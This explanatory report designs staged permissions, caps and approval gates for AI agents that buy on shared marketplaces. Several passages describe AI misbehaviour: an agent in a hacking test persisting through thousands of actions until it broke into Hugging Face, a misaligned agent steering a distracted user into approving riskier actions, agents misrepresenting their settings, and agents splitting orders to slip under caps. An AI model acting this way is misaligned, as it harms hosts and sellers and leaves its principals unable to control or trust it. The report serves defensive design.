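# Staged admission and graduated access for AI agents in shared digital systems

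## What does it mean to admit an AI agent in stages?

Staged admission is a way of letting AI agents act in digital systems that other people also depend on. An agent starts with few permissions, gains more as evidence about its conduct accumulates, and loses some or all of them when something goes wrong. Admission rules already govern drones, self-driving cars, trading algorithms and the bots that edit Wikipedia. General-purpose AI agents are newer, and the companies that run shops, payment networks and websites disagree about whether to admit them at all.

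An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. The term covers the model together with its software, tools and credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to log in). A system that chooses and buys a printer is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only recommends one is not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. The line between agents and ordinary automation is less obvious. *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, offers a usable test, which is whether one can define success without specifying every step. A script that reorders paper on the first Monday of the month fails this test because its steps are all specified in advance.

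### The purchasing agent and what each party can lose

A dental practice with eight employees might use an agent to buy supplies on a large online marketplace. The office manager gives the agent a monthly budget and asks it to keep the practice stocked with gloves, printer paper and cleaning fluid. The agent searches the listings, compares prices and delivery dates, places the orders and pays.

The marketplace is a *shared digital system*, a digital service or network with many users, most of whom did not choose the agent and can be harmed by it. The company that runs the marketplace is the *host*, and it can admit, limit or remove an agent. The dental practice is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that builds or supplies the agent is the *provider*. The sellers on the marketplace had no say in the practice's choice of agent, but they will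 be packing its orders.

The host's potential losses include advertising income. Retailers earn much bigger margins on advertising than on goods, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), and an agent does not buy on impulse after seeing a banner. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon has also complained that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad impressions before it bills advertisers. Most of the loss seems not to have happened yet. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said after the third quarter of 2026 that outside agents had not yet had a significant effect on advertising revenue, according to Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting.

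Hosts more often cite security as their reason for refusing an agent. Amazon said that Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, appears to capture and store customers' credentials and to scrape account data. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on those specific claims (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Both motives can be real at once, so it is hard for outsiders to judge a host's stated reason for refusing an agent.

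Sellers lose some of their ways to reach buyers. Katherine Black, a retail consultant whom Marketplace interviewed, expects advertising aimed at agents to look more like an auction, in which sellers bid to be included or to offer the lowest price. Sellers also bear some of the cost of simple mistakes, such as when they have to take back forty boxes of gloves in the wrong size.

The dental practice risks losing money and running out of supplies. Visa gave 22 models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks, and 42.8% of the runs failed, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese report on the American shopping season. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model decided to buy something anyway. Accounts differ on how often it chose the wrong product. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox* reports mismatched goods in more than half of the failed runs, while 凤凰网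 reports them in only some of the cases where the model bought something. The test did not include real payments, so it measures bad choices but not financial losses.

Who pays for an agent's bad choice depends on the shop and the card. Best Buy's terms hold the customer responsible for what a digital agent does, while American Express has introduced protection against certain charges caused by agent errors, as NDTV Profit reported. Target changed its terms to treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

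The provider needs shops to admit its agent. Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to offset the agent's running costs with fees on the purchases it completes (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). An agent that cannot enter the largest shops earns fewer fees and is worth less to its users.

### Who is asking, and what may it do?

A host that receives a request has two things to settle. *Authentication* establishes who is making the request. *Authorisation* settles what that party may do. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, separated the two in 1975 and gave an example from an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the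 reservation clerk, so that a request from the police reaches the right level of management. Both clerks can prove who they are equally well, and they still have different powers. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for any entity in a computer system that holds authorisations. Here the word keeps its narrower meaning, the party for whom the agent acts.)

Password authentication can show that a request comes from the dental practice's account, but not whether the office manager or an AI agent sent it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes looking for ways for access systems to tell agents from humans and link each agent to the user who delegated the task.

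A *permission* is a technically enforced right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading a price list, submitting an order below $50 or changing a delivery address. Technical enforcement matters because an agent may misread or lose track of a written rule, such as "never spend more than $200" in the office manager's instructions to it. If the marketplace's checkout software rejects any order above $200 from that agent, the limit holds whatever the agent does.

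*Least privilege* is the rule that every user and program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The purchasing agent needs to search, order from a few categories of goods and spend from a capped budget. It does not need to change the practice's bank details or open new accounts.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to clerks. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set minimal permissions for an agent if nobody can fully foresee at deployment which actions its work will require, and they leave the question to the public. If the usual gloves sell out, for example, the agent may have to write to a seller or try one the practice has never used. It stalls if it has too few permissions, but granting permissions for every contingency would give it many it will seldom need. Staging partly solves this problem because a host can grant few permissions at first and add more once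 experience has shown what the work requires.

The World Economic Forum usefully distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent itself works out how to reach its goal, and authority is the set of permissions it holds. An agent can plan a complex purchase with complete autonomy and still have no authority to make it.

### Exclusion, the user's login, or stages

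The simplest policy for a host is to exclude agents. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, after Meta refused its requests to remove the agent from the site (MediaPost, *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent*, 2026). Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands do not let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网. Exclusion has precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation that systems deny access by default and identify the conditions under which they permit it.

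Excluding an agent can hurt the host as well as customers, because the agent may take its order to a competitor. Digiday reported that by December Amazon was reconsidering its block on Muse. Exclusion also works only if the host can recognise the agent. Software can identify itself to a website with a line of text called a "user-agent string". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant, declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

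Perplexity's Comet is the leading example of the opposite arrangement, in which the customer signs in and the assistant gets full access to the account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the browser on the customer's machine to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, and the customer's machine carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

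That detail decided a court case between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". In September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

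The ruling weakens one legal means of excluding agents but does not give them a general right of entry. The court assessed likely success on an early record and left claims in contract and tort open. Cooley points out that an agent that contacts the host directly from its provider's servers could fare differently.

The login route needs no cooperation from the host, so the dental practice can pick any agent it likes. But the agent then holds every permission that the practice's account holds, including those it will never need. A host that sees only the account also cannot easily restrict the agent without restricting the customer. American Express has moved against such logins. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes the company's notice telling customers that an agent which signs in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect".

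Admission in stages lies between these policies. A *stage* is a defined set of permissions and limits that an agent holds until someone moves it up or down. A *gate* is the test, record or approval an agent needs to move from one stage to the next. *Revocation* means withdrawing permissions the agent already holds. The marketplace might at first let the purchasing agent search and fill a basket while the office manager places the order. After some weeks without errors, it might let the agent place small orders alone. If the agent then ordered four thousand gloves by mistake, the marketplace might return it to filling baskets.

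Parts of such a scheme exist. Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not check out, according to NDTV Profit. Sostav reports that Walmart creates a profile for the agent and ties it to the buyer's account, and that the buyer can confirm purchases and set spending limits. UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement* describes agents from Amazon's cloud division that buy business software only within the budget, product categories and approval rules the customer sets. This service is close to the dental practice's case, except that Amazon, the host, also supplies the agent.

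A spending cap alone is not a staged scheme, though, because a customer can set it on the first day and never look at it again. Staging adds the gate, which requires evidence before access widens. Commercial terms can take the place of that evidence. In the month it shut out Muse, Amazon opened its seller tools to Anthropic's Claude (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*). Jassy has indicated that Amazon could work with other outside agents if the parties agree on suitable commercial terms.

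The World Economic Forum compares the process to taking on a new employee, whose duties grow as trust does, but notes that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation that it wants to protect. An employer can also inspect and supervise its own recruit in ways that a marketplace cannot when one stranger built the agent and another instructed it. Work on these outside agents is less developed. Booth and colleagues limit their first effort to agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

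Admitting an agent in stages requires more of the host than isolating it or giving it open access. Saltzer and Schroeder found that controlled sharing, in which a system decides item by item who may do what, needs far more complex machinery than a choice between those two extremes. They also noted that when an owner withdraws access to a file someone is using, letting the user finish may be unsafe and cutting them off may be disruptive. A marketplace faces the same choice when it reduces an agent's access halfway through an order.

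### Release, trusted users and admission

Staged admission concerns only a host's decision about what an agent may do inside the host's own system. Public discussion often confuses this with two decisions that developers make for different reasons. A developer decides whether to release a model, and may also decide to limit its strongest capabilities to vetted people. For example, OpenAI, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, verify identities, monitor use and can revoke access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

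The answers can differ, since a developer can release a model to the whole world while the marketplace still refuses orders from any agent built on it. A more capable model also doesn't always make a more dangerous agent, because the risk also depends on credentials, tools and network access, as Biometric Update observes. An agent with a mediocre model and the practice's payment card and full login can do more damage on a marketplace than an agent with a far better model that can only read listings.

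Admission became pressing in 2026 because agents that can complete purchases reached ordinary customers before hosts had settled on rules for them. Muse passed 10 million downloads within about three months of its September launch. The Ninth Circuit's decision was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Security incidents in which agents under test reached other organisations' systems also raised concern. NIST's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

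AI agents still account for a tiny share of online trade. The consultancy Bain & Company puts their share of global e-commerce transactions at 0.4%, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, as Landymore reports, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier. Morgan Stanley forecasts that agents could account for 10–20% of American online purchases by 2030, though that may prove far too high. For now, low volumes give hosts some room to try out admission rules while most mistakes do little harm.

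## How can an agent's access be divided into stages?

A host can limit at least six aspects of an agent's access: the kinds of operation it can perform, the resources it can reach, the money or volume in each action, the rate of its actions, how long its permissions last, and its right to pass authority to other agents. A stage sets a limit on each of these. *Promotion* moves an agent to a stage with more permissions, and *demotion* moves it to one with fewer.

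### Six dimensions of access

Most schemes first divide access by the kind of operation. Reading a price list changes nothing, and proposing an order changes nothing until a person accepts it. Operations that do change something differ in how easily they can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, classifies drafting an email as reversible, and sending one, executing a trade or deleting a database as irreversible. An order on a marketplace can change from reversible to irreversible. The dental practice can usually cancel its glove order until the seller packs it, but after that somebody has to pay for the return.

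The risk of an operation also depends on the resource it touches. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), sets a rule for each pairing of operation and environment. The agent may read anywhere without asking, and it may change things freely in development, where engineers try out code. It must notify someone of a change in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and get approval before changing anything in production, the system that customers use. It needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and it may not delete anything in production. For the purchasing agent, the resources are product categories, sellers and account records. It needs the practice's past orders to restock sensibly, but not the stored bank details.

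A cap on the money or volume in each action stops a single large mistake, such as an order for four thousand gloves, but only a limit on the rate or running total will stop forty orders of a hundred gloves each. The Kubernetes design therefore gives every agent a budget for tool calls, changes within a time window and spending. The World Economic Forum also recommends such limits because an agent stuck in a planning loop can run up a large computing bill for its own organisation without buying anything.

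Permissions also need to expire. Tomašev and colleagues would grant access to sensitive systems only for as long as the immediate task takes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* limits each approval to a single exact action, after which it expires, so an agent with approval for four boxes of gloves cannot reuse it for four hundred.

An agent's access can include the right to pass authority to other agents. The purchasing agent might delegate its price comparisons to a second agent, which might bring in a third. The World Economic Forum's rule is that no agent can pass on authority it does not hold, and that the receiving agent may do only what both agents' permissions allow. That rule does not protect a budget, because an agent with a $200 cap could create ten helpers with $200 each, and no helper would exceed its parent's cap. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, solves this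 by reserving each helper's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and debiting the helper's spending from the parent. It also sends every approval request to the human at the top of the chain, so a parent agent cannot approve its own helper's requests.

### Why one scale of autonomy is not enough

It would be simpler to give each agent one grade for autonomy, as engineers do for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a careful scale with five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

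A user acting as an *operator* makes the plans and does most of the work, while the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences, but the agent plans and carries out the task, and the user may have no direct way to edit its work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the agent's log and press an emergency off-switch.

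Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice by its developer, who can make even a very capable agent consult its user at every step. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision, but can do nothing else, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

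The scale measures how much an agent involves its user, so a host that used it to measure access would misjudge the risk. A purchasing agent at the observer level that can only read listings is safer than one at the approver level that has the practice's payment card and a hurried office manager approving its purchases. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that earns revenue once a user clicks "approve" carries risks close to those of an agent that needs no click. They propose that independent bodies certify an agent's maximum level, but even from an accurate certificate, the marketplace would learn how much the agent involves the practice and little about what it can do to sellers.

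In the 2026 workshop paper *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat objects to rating autonomy on a single scale and splits it into eight functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration (creating and directing other agents), memory and learning. Donnat gives the example of a share-trading agent that gathers news, interprets it and plans trades by itself, but trades only within limits set by its owner and cannot create other agents or learn on the job. A single scale would rate this agent as fairly autonomous, and could give the same rating to an agent that plans little and executes without limits, although the two need quite different controls.

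The other half of Donnat's model is the boundary between AI agents and the human economy. It has six adjustable points of entry: legal standing, finance, digital platforms, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. (Donnat's term for them is "gates", a word that here keeps its other meaning, the test between two stages.) Each entry point can be open, closed or conditional on the agent's profile. For example, an agent that can create sub-agents might make ordinary payments but need a human co-signer to borrow money or buy shares. Donnat writes the relation between the two halves as

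A_actual ⊆ A_pract(a, m) ∩ A_auth(a, m) ⊆ A_theor(a)

where *a* is the configuration of the agent and *m* the setting of the six entry points. The agent's capabilities fix what it could do in theory (A_theor). Its configuration and the entry points together fix what is practicable (A_pract) and what the rules authorise (A_auth), and its actual conduct (A_actual) falls where those two overlap. This seems too optimistic, since Donnat also notes that agents can act outside the rules. The formula holds only where software enforces the rules.

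The model is most useful for showing how a safe arrangement can become unsafe in small steps. In Donnat's example, competition leads the trading firm to remove its agent's position limits and let it use derivatives platforms (derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset). The firm's human signatories still have to hold the contracts, which limits the damage. Later, a new law lets automated entities enter binding commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept orders directly from agents. The agent can now bind the firm to contracts faster than anyone can supervise, although each change looked reasonable to whoever made it.

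A marketplace would struggle to apply Donnat's conditions because they depend on knowing the agent's configuration. A rating of "high" planning autonomy is not yet a measurement, and Donnat concedes that agents may misrepresent their own settings. A marketplace knows its own entry points much better than it knows a stranger's agent, so it makes sense to define stages mainly by what its software can enforce from outside the agent, such as limits on categories, amounts and rates.

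### A ladder, a profile and permissions that follow risk

In a September 2026 opinion piece for FedScoop, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed three levels of authority for AI in US federal agencies. Advisory systems read approved information and propose outputs for a person to act on. Bounded agents take reversible actions inside narrow environments, with short-lived credentials and full logs. Consequential agents can run code in live systems, alter important records, send messages outside the agency without review, or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before granting this third level of authority, an agency would need an independent evaluation of the agent, continuous monitoring, a fast way to revoke credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

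The ladder is easy to understand but too coarse for a marketplace, because it doesn't account separately for how much or how fast an agent spends. Every order has a financial effect, so an agent that buys one $12 packet of paper would arguably belong on the top level, beside an agent that can rewrite a federal database. Tsipursky's companion idea, an "authority statement" for every agent that an agency buys, is more useful here. The statement would list the agent's credentials, network reach, data access and the actions it can take without human approval. Officials would approve any increase in that authority as deliberately as they approve access to sensitive systems.

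The World Economic Forum's playbook expands such a statement into a full record, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It classifies the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For each consequential action, it records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, and who must approve it. A profile covers one agent in one workflow, so an agent that buys gloves and answers patients' emails would need two profiles. First releases have narrow permissions, and any expansion requires new evidence and new signatures.

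Some facts in the playbook weaken its comparison between an agent and a new employee. Many agents may run on the same model, so one flaw can appear in all of them on the same day, which does not happen with new employees. Rehearsals cannot fully reproduce live conditions. The playbook also leaves open what should happen when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent work under different approval rules, which will be common on a marketplace.

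Tomašev and colleagues propose matching an agent's permissions to the risk of its task. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could hold standing permissions based on its organisation, a safety certification or a good reputation score. High-stakes work would require fresh permission each time, with human approval where appropriate. This limits the damage if outsiders trick an agent into misusing its credentials, because the agent has no standing access to sensitive systems. They also propose "semantic" constraints, which specify the operations allowed and not just the tool. Instead of "may use the checkout", a permission would read "may reorder medium gloves from sellers the practice has used before". If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel its active credentials and those of every agent it had delegated to.

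These proposals mostly differ in what they grade. The FedScoop ladder grades an agent by the most serious thing it can do, the playbook grades a single use of an agent, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* grades the task at hand. Grading smaller units allows tighter limits but requires more decisions. An online shop can make many of these decisions easily, because each order already has a price, a category and a seller. An agency whose agents write free-form messages to the public would find this much harder.

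### Accounts with more rights than any task needed

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a lender that introduced agents without a way to limit their access by task. The agents checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. To retrieve credit records, verify documents and look up the lender's policies, they needed service accounts, which are logins for software. The lender's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description. It had no procedure for fitting an account to one agent's task, so the agents received far more permissions than any single task required. Access reviews later found permissions that no role could justify.

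The evidence is a retrospective account by practitioners who worked on this one deployment. The lender's audit and operating records are confidential, and the software published with the study runs on synthetic data, so outsiders cannot check the finding. Guda and colleagues do not count the surplus permissions or report that an agent abused any tool. The study cannot show how common excessive access is, but its explanation of how such access arises is plausible, because giving a new agent an existing kind of account takes much less work than designing a new one.

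The proposed remedy is to route every tool call through a checkpoint that allows only the operations listed for the agent's role and workflow. This protection fails if the agent can reach the tool another way. On a marketplace, for example, the purchasing agent could get around the $50 order limit on its own identity if it could also sign in with the office manager's password. The checkpoint also doesn't catch misuse of permitted operations, such as performing one for a bad reason.

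Software might draw up the list of permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system in which a model judges which of 15 permissions a task needs. Riskier permissions require more confidence. In one configuration, the thresholds were 0.7 for the riskiest group, 0.5 for the middle group and 0.3 for the safest. Before the experiments, the researchers set a standard for use in real companies. Undershoot (granting too little) had to be below 10%, and precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) had to average at least 0.90. If a system only just met this standard, about one in ten of the permissions it granted could still be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for reading price lists, but access to payments would still need a fixed limit.

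### The purchasing agent in four stages

The marketplace could combine the six dimensions into four stages for the dental practice's agent. The figures below are illustrative, and a real host would set them from its own records of returns, complaints and losses.

| Stage | Permissions | Caps | Approvals | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Read listings, prices and delivery dates | 300 page requests an hour; no spending | None | Repeatedly exceeding the rate, or trying to open other customers' data (suspension) |
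| Proposing | Also read the practice's past orders, fill a basket and draft messages to sellers | One open basket; no spending by the agent | The office manager places every order and sends every message | Repeated wrong items or quantities; any attempt to check out |
| Small orders | Also reorder returnable goods from sellers the practice has used before | $50 an order; $150 a week | The manager gets a notice and has two hours to cancel; anything else goes back to the basket | A badly wrong quantity; an attempt to split one large order into several small ones; frequent cancellations |
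| Regular buying | Also use new sellers and hand price searches to helper agents | $200 an order; $1,000 a month, helpers included; permissions lapse after 90 days | The manager approves non-returnable goods and the first order from any new seller | Attempts to get round a cap; justified complaints from sellers; a change of model or tools |

The agent may not change bank details, open accounts or buy on credit at any stage. A demoted agent normally drops one stage, but stolen credentials or an attempt to enter other accounts would justify suspending it at any stage. A change of model also justifies a demotion, even though neither the agent nor the practice is at fault, because the earlier record belongs to a different system. How long an agent must keep a good record before each promotion is a separate problem.

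The approvals follow the three forms in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): the agent proceeds alone, it notifies the user and leaves a short time to cancel, or it waits for a decision. The guide's example of a 30-second cancellation window is too short for an office manager who is talking to a patient. A marketplace can allow two hours if it doesn't send the order to the seller until the window closes. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) adds the sensible rule that an agent should never face a weaker approval requirement than its user. If the manager has to enter a code from her phone to add a delivery address, the same request from the agent should require at least that.

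### Many small orders

Suppose the agent misreads the practice's stock records and keeps ordering gloves at $45 a box. Each order is below the $50 cap and goes to a familiar seller. Without another limit, twenty orders a day would cost $900. The weekly cap of $150 stops the agent after three boxes, because a fourth would bring the total to $180. In the last stage, helpers' spending counts towards the monthly cap, so the agent cannot use them to exceed it.

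The limits in the table are less effective against slow waste. An agent that spends its full $150 every week on gloves nobody needs will spend $7,800 in a year without breaking a rule. Guda and colleagues' checkpoint also misses this kind of misuse within granted rights. The marketplace has no record of what the practice's staff use, so someone at the practice has to compare that with what the agent buys. A monthly summary would probably work better than another cap, because a cap low enough to prevent waste would also block necessary orders.

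Harm can also add up across customers. If 5,000 practices use the same agent and a faulty update makes each copy place and cancel two orders a day, sellers face 10,000 cancellations daily even though every account stays within its limits. The marketplace therefore also needs a limit on the combined activity of all agents from one provider, which no single row of the table can contain. It also needs a way to demote all of those agents at once.

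In the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, an agent undergoing an internal test of its hacking abilities took roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to FedScoop. Many failed, but by persisting the agent eventually found a chain of steps that worked. Unlike a run of permitted orders, these actions were an attack, but a host that judged each action separately would have missed the pattern in both cases. Failed attempts should therefore count as grounds for demotion, as attempts to check out or get round a cap do in the table.

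### Requests that nobody reads

When users are asked for too many approvals, they start clicking "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then automatically blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. The table roughly follows this pattern. The agent cannot change bank details, it can place small, familiar orders with a notice, and it needs the manager's approval for new sellers and goods she cannot return.

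Fatigue is most likely at the proposing stage, because the manager has to place every order herself. If the agent presented each item separately, a practice that buys 15 items a week would generate 15 requests. The limit of one open basket lets the agent combine them into a single weekly request, which she is more likely to read. Tomašev and colleagues say the number of agents one person can reliably oversee still has to be established, and they expect it to vary with the task.

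Products now on sale handle this trade-off poorly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines five commercial agents, finds that the commercial agents tend to offer only two options: constant requests, or decisions by AI guardrails that users cannot always control. Most of the commercial agents let users edit or withdraw permissions later, but few of the systems in the research literature do. For ordinary purchases, a fixed cap at checkout is better than either option because it interrupts nobody and does not depend on a model judging the situation correctly.

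An agent could also exploit a manager's inattention. Feng and colleagues ask how to detect a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, that gradually gets a disengaged user to approve riskier actions. Delivering approval requests through the same channel in which the agent works increases this risk. *Context Kubernetes* assesses four enterprise platforms and finds that all of them do this, and that none requires a channel the agent cannot read or write to. For large orders, the marketplace could instead text the manager its own summary of the basket, so that the agent has no part in describing what she is approving.

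Fatigue also makes the evidence for promotion less reliable, because a manager who approves forty baskets unread leaves the same log as one who checks all forty and finds no mistakes. The World Economic Forum suggests rotating approvers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. The marketplace might occasionally show the manager a dummy basket with an obvious error, such as an order for four thousand gloves. If she approves it, her recent approvals should count for little when the agent is considered for promotion.

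## How much good conduct justifies more access?

Starting every new agent at the lowest stage burdens the good ones. The dental practice's agent may be reliable from its first day, but the marketplace will still make the office manager place every order herself. The reasons for treating newcomers this way predate AI agents and come from online auctions, games and support groups, where people could escape a bad reputation by registering again under another name.

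### Why newcomers start low

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large population of strangers who meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name, and newcomers replace some of the players each round.

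If nobody can change names, the players can safely trust newcomers. They punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so nobody gains by cheating. This stops working when new names are free, because a player can cheat and then return under a new name as a trusted newcomer. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single act of cheating would not work in a large population either. Somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble for fun in almost every round, so cooperation would soon end for everyone.

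Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Anyone who takes a new name must go through this again, so players have a reason to protect the old one. If α is the fraction of players who leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95 when a tenth of them leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with a large population and occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. Unless established players have more to lose than newcomers, they would gain by cheating and returning under a new name.

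Ordinary commerce already imposes dues on newcomers. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but post them to a known buyer at once. A marketplace could similarly make a new agent pay in advance and wait longer for delivery.

Agents make it even easier to start over under a new name. One person can put thousands of them through probation at the same time, without having to sit through each one as a human fraudster would, so a waiting period alone deters very little. If every new agent could spend $150 a week, someone with a hundred agents could spend $15,000 a week. The marketplace therefore needs to attach the record to parties that are harder to replace, such as the dental practice and the provider. A bad record should follow the practice to its next agent, but a good one should stay with the agent that earned it, because the next agent may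 work differently.

A host could charge an entry fee instead, so that each new name costs money. Unlike dues, a fee wastes nothing, because the money only changes hands. But it has to be high enough to deter the richest cheat. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and losing a given sum matters a hundredth as much to a wealthy player as to a poor one. Cheating once gains 1, so only a fee of about 100 would deter the wealthy player. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 from taking part, so that fee would keep them out. Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond that players forfeit for misconduct, but a central authority would have to judge their conduct. A marketplace already has such an authority, so a refundable deposit might suit it better than a fee.

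One of their conclusions counts against staged admission. They find that starting newcomers with low stakes is less efficient than requiring dues, because established players receive the value of the dues, while no one receives the value lost by keeping stakes low. However, their model treats reputation only as a motive to behave well, not as a sign of skill. A host also needs to know whether an agent is competent, and neither a fee nor a deposit is evidence of that.

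### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets each order wrong with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 299 orders without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on an agent's error rate is just under 1 in 100, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all correctly. The probability that this particular agent is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

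| Error rate to rule out | Clean orders needed | Time for one practice | Time for 5,000 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Nearly 2 years | About 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 19 years | About a day and a half |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 190 years | About 2 weeks |

The times assume three orders a week from each practice, which is what the small-orders stage allows if every order reaches the $50 cap. One dental practice can't produce enough evidence in a reasonable time to rule out even fairly common mistakes. Pooling the records of many practices could provide enough evidence sooner, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the records are independent.

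The spending cap on each order determines how much a trial is likely to cost. An agent that gets 1 order in 100 wrong will make about three mistakes in 299 orders. If each mistake wastes a full order at the cap, the expected loss is about $150 with a $50 cap and about $15,000 with a $5,000 cap. If the tasks are otherwise alike, both trials give the same evidence about the error rate. Stopping at the first mistake would limit the loss to one order, if someone notices the mistake in time.

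The marketplace can use the same arithmetic to decide how fast to raise the cap. Suppose it will accept an average loss of 50 cents an order at the highest error rate that is plausible given the agent's record. The number of clean orders the agent needs then rises in proportion to the cap, from about 300 for a $50 cap to 1,200 for a $200 cap and 30,000 for a $5,000 cap.

Requiring a record with no mistakes also turns away good agents. An agent that averages one mistake per 1,000 orders has a 26% chance of making at least one in a 299-order trial. The marketplace could allow one mistake and lengthen the trial to 473 orders. This gives the same assurance that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 100, and it cuts the good agent's chance of failure to about 8%.

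### Mistakes too rare to count

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need 11 billion miles and about 500 years to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

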